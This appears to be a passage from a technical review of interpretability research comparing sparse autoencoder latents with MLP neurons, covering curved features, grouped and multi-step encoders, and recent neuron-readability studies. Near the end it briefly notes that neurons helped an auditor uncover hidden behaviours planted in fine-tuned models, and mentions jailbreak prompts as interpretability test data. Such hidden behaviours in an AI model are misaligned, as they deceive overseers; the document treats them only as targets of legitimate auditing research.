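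Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts also explain why steering with one latent often works badly. Suppose the activation is at red, (1, 0), and you want to move it a quarter of the way round the circle, to (0, 1). Adding the decoder row (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is only halfway to the target angle and 1.4 times as long as it should be. Adding three times the row turns the activation 72°, but makes it more than three times as long as it should be. To stay on the circle, you also have to remove red.

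### Latents that work in groups

Dalili and Mahdavi adapted the SAE to such features by arranging its latents in groups that switch on or off together. In their subspace-aware SAE, SASA, the encoder keeps the groups whose vectors of readings are longest. The latents in an active group can take any values, including negative ones, so a group can represent a position in a plane or a larger space. A further penalty discourages the use of unnecessary dimensions within a group.

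The experiment compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2. All had 24,576 decoder rows and about 120 active latents, which SASA arranged in groups of six. Reconstruction quality here measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when it uses the SAE's reconstruction of its activations. A score of 100% means it predicts as well as it does with the original activations. "Families" are sets such as weekdays, countries and colours.

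| Measure | SASA | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction quality | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| First letters fully absorbed | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption in families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Telling which family member is present | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The fourth result is the most convincing, because each method was limited to six decoder rows for tasks such as identifying which weekday a text mentions. The family absorption score probably favours SASA, because it compares a whole SASA group with single latents. With groups of two, the score rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE. SASA also loses more in reconstruction than the small gap suggests, since 1.3% lost is over four times as much as 0.3%.

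The automated score may be lower because a group covering many related values is harder to describe. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions within it. But a group can also combine unrelated things. On synthetic data, the groups matched to one-dimensional features used about four dimensions even with the penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding the right space doesn't provide meaningful axes within it, and they often had to inspect the groups by hand.

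### What each encoder can detect

The shape of a concept matters for the encoder as well as the decoder. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. This works well on a circle of fixed radius, because a straight line can cut off a single arc, but less well when the radius varies. Suppose the latent for orange has the encoder column (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.9. At strength (radius) 1, a hue 30° away gives a reading of 0.87, so the latent correctly does not fire. At strength 1.1, the same hue gives a reading of 0.95, and the latent fires.

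Competition between TopK latents can prevent this mistake. If the neighbouring hue has its own latent and only one latent can fire, that hue's latent fires because its value, 1.1, is the highest. TopK latents can therefore separate concepts by angle at any strength.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested these limits with clusters of points in a plane, treating each cluster as a concept. Some clusters were far from the centre, where a line can separate them from the rest, and others were too close to the centre for any line to do so. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. A latent scores 0.5 if it fires on every input from its concept and on twice as many inputs from other concepts. TopK latents scored about the same on both clusters, but not very high on either.

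TopK has a different weakness. It uses the same number of latents for every input. In another test, five clusters filled between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE called SpaDE, which replaces dot products with distances. Each latent has a reference point, and the latents with the nearest points share the activation. SpaDE scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. On image patches from ten classes, encoded by DINOv2, its best latents also matched the classes better than those of the other designs. They matched a few classes, such as French horns, perfectly.

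These experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, so each input belonged to a single cluster. A language model's activation vector probably contains many features at once, and its distance to a reference point then depends on all of them. SpaDE can also divide one concept among several specialised latents, so it may be more likely to tile a concept than to represent it with a single latent.

### Encoding in several steps

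A one-step encoder cannot recover some features even though they lie along a single direction. According to *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), language models can pack features too densely for an SAE's linear readout to recover them.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces the matching-pursuit SAE, which picks the decoder row with the largest reading, subtracts that row's contribution from the activation vector, and repeats the process on what is left. In the hand-worked example, a French legal text with French at 2 and legal at 1 has the activation vector (1.4, 0.8), and the ordinary encoder did not detect the legal feature. Matching pursuit also starts with French, at 1.4, and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8). The legal latent's reading is now 0.64, so it fires in the second step. Further steps bring the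 two strengths closer and closer to 2 and 1.

Costa and colleagues tested the matching-pursuit SAE on a synthetic tree of 20 general and specific concepts. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the general concepts, while a Matryoshka SAE separated the levels but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the relations within them, unless concepts on the same level overlapped strongly. On CLIP, many of its latents fired on both pictures and captions, whereas the latents of ordinary SAEs mostly fired on one or the other.

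The matching-pursuit SAE also reconstructed the activations of four vision models better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. But better reconstruction may not mean that an SAE has recovered the features more accurately. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between the true directions on SynthSAEBench, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. The other designs explained less, as expected on a harder problem. The extra encoding steps had apparently let the matching-pursuit SAEs fit the interference between overlapping features. Bricken and colleagues' worry about methods that are "too strong" therefore also applies to an encoder with several steps.

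### Grouping the tiles afterwards

When an ordinary SAE tiles a curve, its reconstruction can still contain the whole curve. Researchers can try to put the tiles back together, as Engels and colleagues did when they found the weekday circle.

Their method assumes that the decoder rows of a group point in similar directions, which needn't be true. Rows on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions and are linked only through the rows between them. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents by whether they tend to fire together or separately, after adjusting for how often each one fires. In a small comparison, with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, this separated the concepts clearly, while cosine similarity between decoder rows did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the same method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that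 nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers still regard grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to a mixture of things obscure which latents fire together.

A latent that covers only part of a curve can also be useful. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve, and families of latents divide the curve into stretches. The researchers compare these latents to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. A latent that fires over one range of counts reliably detects that range, even though it takes the whole family to represent the count.

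*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* reports such tidy tiles in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models for ordered quantities that the model can work out locally from the tokens. Tasks that require combining information across positions, or extracting meaning, gave more complicated or incoherent shapes.

T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, found latents that fire most strongly near a particular position in the line. The latents' automatic labels often didn't describe their role in counting, so someone who read only those labels would probably not have discovered that the model counts characters.

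## Comparison with the network's own neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed unreadable. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues argued that the neuron is the network's most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron scored 0 in their ratings, which strongly supported this claim. In late 2026, however, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme reported that most neurons in current language models are readable. They define "one job" differently from researchers who test latents, so the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

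### How a neuron reads and writes

These neurons are the hidden units of an MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes one token position at a time. In its older form, an MLP computes

MLP(x) = φ(x·W_in + b_in)·W_out + b_out

where φ is a simple nonlinearity. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that an SAE performs the same operation. Each neuron has a column of W_in that it reads with and a row of W_out that it writes with. The main differences are that an MLP typically has only about four neurons per dimension, and that training adjusts its weights to predict text, with no penalty for using many neurons at once.

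Most recent open models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two reading vectors. One gives a gate value g, the other gives a value u, and the neuron's activation is

a = σ(g)·u

Here σ(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. With a common choice of σ, g = 3 and u = 2 give an activation of 5.7, while g = 3 and u = −2 give −5.7. If g is −3, the gate is nearly closed, so u = 2 gives only −0.3.

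The neuron adds its activation a times its writing vector to the network's running total, so a negative activation pushes the total in the opposite direction. Researchers therefore often count each neuron as two units, called poles, one for each sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that a strongly active pole also has roughly one reading direction. When the gate is open, a is close to g·u, and its gradient is u·w_gate + g·w_up. If g and u are similar in size, this gradient points along w_up + w_gate for the positive pole and w_up − w_gate for the negative one. The pole then has one direction for reading and one for writing, as a latent does.

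### Polysemantic neurons and dense latents

Some neurons respond to unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes one neuron that fires on six unrelated short phrases and another that fires only on French.

Superposition could explain the second neuron, but Bricken and colleagues' toy network with a single on/off neuron showed that it isn't the only possible cause. An SAE couldn't separate the two features that the toy neuron responds to, because the neuron's activation is the same for both. An SAE can separate two features only if they produce different activation vectors.

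Neel Nanda's replication of the 2023 work seemed to show that latents and neurons are very different units. The SAE reconstructed the neurons' activations, so each decoder row had one entry per neuron, and 92% of the rows were spread densely over the neurons. If most latents corresponded to single neurons, most rows would have had one large entry and many small ones.

Superposition of features across neurons would produce dense rows, but some of the density may be left over from the random values the rows had before training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders, which imitate an MLP instead of copying its activations, and compared each unit's reading vector with its random starting value. Among units that didn't match a neuron, the median cosine between the two was 0.48. A random starting vector is dense, so a reading vector that has barely moved from it will be dense too.

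### One main job

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

Cammarata helped discover the best-known early example of superposition, in which an image network seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron uses that combination. Almost no neurons in the same network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after architectural improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged. So a lack of room can't have been why those neurons looked incoherent.

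According to Cammarata, most apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from neurons growing offshoots during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection between these steps is clear, and a neuron with "one main job" can have offshoots like this. Someone testing a similar latent against the concept "contains the letters *iy*" would count "do it yourself" as a false positive.

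Neurons and latents are both judged somewhat leniently on their weak activations. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, much as the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on other bridges. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how far down the activation range you look and on what you count as one thing.

The 2023 median rating of 0 may have been accurate, since it came from a tiny model whose few neurons had to cover every kind of text. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change since then to better tools and more modern models. Either could make the old ratings inaccurate for a current network.

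### Dropping the weak activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs (experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

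This is a good reason to concentrate on strong activations, but it doesn't show that a neuron's strong activations have only one meaning. If a neuron fires strongly on recipes and just as strongly on tennis reports, both would remain after weak activations were excluded.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then clustered these traces into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the rest. A mode is a role in the computation, so texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

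They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A judge model given these descriptions was 95% accurate at telling passages on which a neuron fires from random text. Random text makes this fairly easy because even an overly broad description can pass, as "medical text" can for a latent that fires only on drug doses. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description. In the high-activation range, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such substitution could have repaired.

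Tigges and colleagues' figure is for one neuron at a time, so although it looks much better than Paulo and Belrose's result for latents, the two aren't directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose replaced a whole dictionary at once, so the false activations of thousands of units added up, and the predicted activations did about as badly as zeros.

### One concept at a time

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons write instead of what makes them fire. They read each neuron's writing vector with the J-lens, which Elie describes in *J-space, open models*. Researchers nudge the activations at one layer, average the final layer's response over many texts, and convert the result into token scores. Liu and Deng's vocabulary comparison skips the layers in between, so the J-lens should work better for early layers.

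Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, which is based on when it activates, doesn't mention John. You would call this neuron polysemantic if you judged it by the text on which it fires, but it writes the same thing in both contexts. The Gemma latent that makes the model write about hair without firing on the word "hair" is a similar case.

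These definitions are all more lenient than the one that researchers apply to latents in labelled tests:

| Work | What it counts | What "one job" means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Neuron poles | One main use, with related offshoots | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons | One role in the network's computation | Most neurons have one mode or one dominant mode |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases | Doesn't add two unrelated concepts at once | About 99% or more |
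| Labelled tests of latents | Latents | Fires on the concept, only on it, and whenever it is present | Usually worse than a linear probe |

The three neuron results leave out inputs that fit a neuron's role but don't activate it. The latent for words starting with S fails the labelled test because it doesn't activate on "short". It would probably pass under the definitions used in the neuron studies, since it has an obvious main role and adds only one concept. Absorption, the defect that makes latents hardest to trust as detectors, would therefore hardly show up in these studies.

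### Larger models need more neurons

When Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model, they left one always-active expert in each layer untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that counting this shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

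The same team then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In each of the four families of ordinary (dense) models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

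For a single token, 286,000 neurons across Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers is about 4,600 per layer. SAEs typically have an L0 of a few hundred at most. The comparison is fair only if the SAE's reconstruction raises the loss by the same amount. Still, someone who understood each of the 286,000 neurons could struggle to say why the model chose a word, so readable neurons may not provide a short explanation.

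The count also depends on zeroing the other neurons and changing nothing else. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the resulting output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original ones than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately.

A router can also make expert neurons look selective by sending them similar tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The team hasn't yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

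testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the Goodfire results depend on the text that the researchers examined. The post suggests trying jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It reports no experiments, but the objection is reasonable, and it applies equally to latents. Someone who labels a unit from ordinary web pages can't know what it will do on a prompt designed to make the model misbehave.

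### Neurons and latents on the same task

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE latents on subject–verb agreement. Llama-3.1-8B had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". For neurons and latents separately, the researchers estimated how much each one affected the choice of verb, kept the most important ones and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. SAEs trained on the MLP's outputs needed a similar number of latents.

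Neurons had done much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers had used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of its hidden units, which are the neurons in the sense used here. The nonlinearity acts separately on each hidden unit, which encourages individual units to become meaningful during training, but nothing comparable singles out the output entries. Switching to hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating effects closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

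This is strong evidence that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but it doesn't show whether each one stands for a concept, because two hundred polysemantic neurons could also produce the correct verb.

Ye and colleagues tested neurons and SAEs on SAEBench. The table gives results for a middle layer of each model. The probing score is the accuracy of detecting labelled concepts from a few units. Lower absorption is better.

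| Units | Gemma-2-2B probing | Gemma-2-2B absorption | Llama-3.1-8B probing | Llama-3.1-8B absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.879 | 0.097 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.000 | 0.876 | 0.000 |
| Only the 10 most active neurons | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.832 | 0.000 |
| Network with random weights | 0.798 | 0.007 | 0.837 | 0.002 |

SAE latents score slightly higher than neurons on probing, and neurons show no absorption. Both results need to be compared with the random network in the last row, which scores within 0.05 of the SAE on probing and also has almost no absorption. A near-zero absorption score therefore isn't evidence that neurons represent first letters cleanly. With only ten neurons active, which is closer to an SAE's sparsity, the trained network does worse than the random one.

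Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison is more informative because it separates strong activations from the rest, although it uses transcoders instead of SAEs. They showed a language model ten passages for each of two units and asked which unit another passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder units when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole activation range. These results fit both the 2023 ratings, which sampled evenly across the range, and Cammarata's estimate, which gives more weight to strong activations.

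Transcoder units were also much better than neurons at detecting specific phrases. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the researchers picked the transcoder unit and the neuron that best detected it in Gemma 3 4B. The text on which the chosen unit fired most strongly contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder units and for none of the neurons. Yet on the usual probing tasks, single neurons did at least as well as single transcoder units in every model tested. A neuron can evidently help to tell two sets of texts apart without standing for the concept that distinguishes them.

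In practical use, neurons seem to have much the same strengths and weaknesses as latents. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both what makes them fire and what they write. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had also found that SAE latents were worse than a trained probe at detecting harmful requests.

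Shone and Dunlap also steered models by adding the neurons' writing vectors to the activations, and this worked about as well as trained methods. In AxBench, decoder rows did much worse than the best trained methods, but the two studies used different models, concepts and selection rules, so this doesn't establish that neurons steer better than decoder rows. Arad and colleagues got better results from latents when they selected them by their effects, which suggests that part of the neurons' apparent advantage could come from choosing the right units. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and using them requires no dictionary or labels.

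### Dictionary units that copy neurons

Some learned units overlap with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder unit a "neuron feature" if its reading and writing vectors each have a cosine above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of a single neuron. In one transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of units were neuron features, but they accounted for 63.8% of all firings. In the largest Gemma 3 model, they made up 37.1% of units and 82.8% of firings. So even if Nanda's count of dense rows held for modern models, it wouldn't measure how often the dense latents fire.

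Units that match neurons are also more likely to recur across training seeds. Two 32,000-unit transcoders trained from different seeds shared about 9,800 units, and 7,600 of these matched a neuron. With a million units each, the transcoders shared only about 22,000, and just under half of these matched a neuron.

The researchers then compared how the outputs of each transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in the input. For Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two sets of responses was about 0.3. The neuron-matching units alone reached this value, while all the other units together reached only about 0.05. A unit without a matching neuron may still describe the input correctly, but by this measure it contributes little to imitating the MLP. However, the test covers only small changes, and SAEs that reconstruct activations are not designed to imitate an MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski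 found a similar pattern in SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but with fewer units that match neurons.

Some of the other units are still useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 fire, and none of them is specific to red. The transcoder has units that combine two to four neurons and respond to red alone. On the texts where such a unit fires, the neurons' activations form a cluster separate from their activations for unrelated concepts. Dictionary learning is supposed to find units like these, and it is hard to see how examining the neurons one at a time would produce a "red" detector.

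Readable neurons weaken one argument for training a dictionary on an MLP, but they aren't evidence that the dictionary's latents are polysemantic. A latent that copies a readable neuron has the same meaning as that neuron, and one that combines several neurons may come closer to standing for a single concept than any of them does.

Researchers still disagree about the neurons themselves. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) describes neurons as polysemantic, with each contributing to several features depending on the context. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects no superposition in these neurons, partly because it would cause too much interference, but does expect it in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. The residual stream has to compress more information,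 and it has no neurons of its own. Many SAEs, including those behind the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, reconstruct activations from the residual stream, so even readable MLP neurons wouldn't be an equivalent substitute for these SAEs' features.
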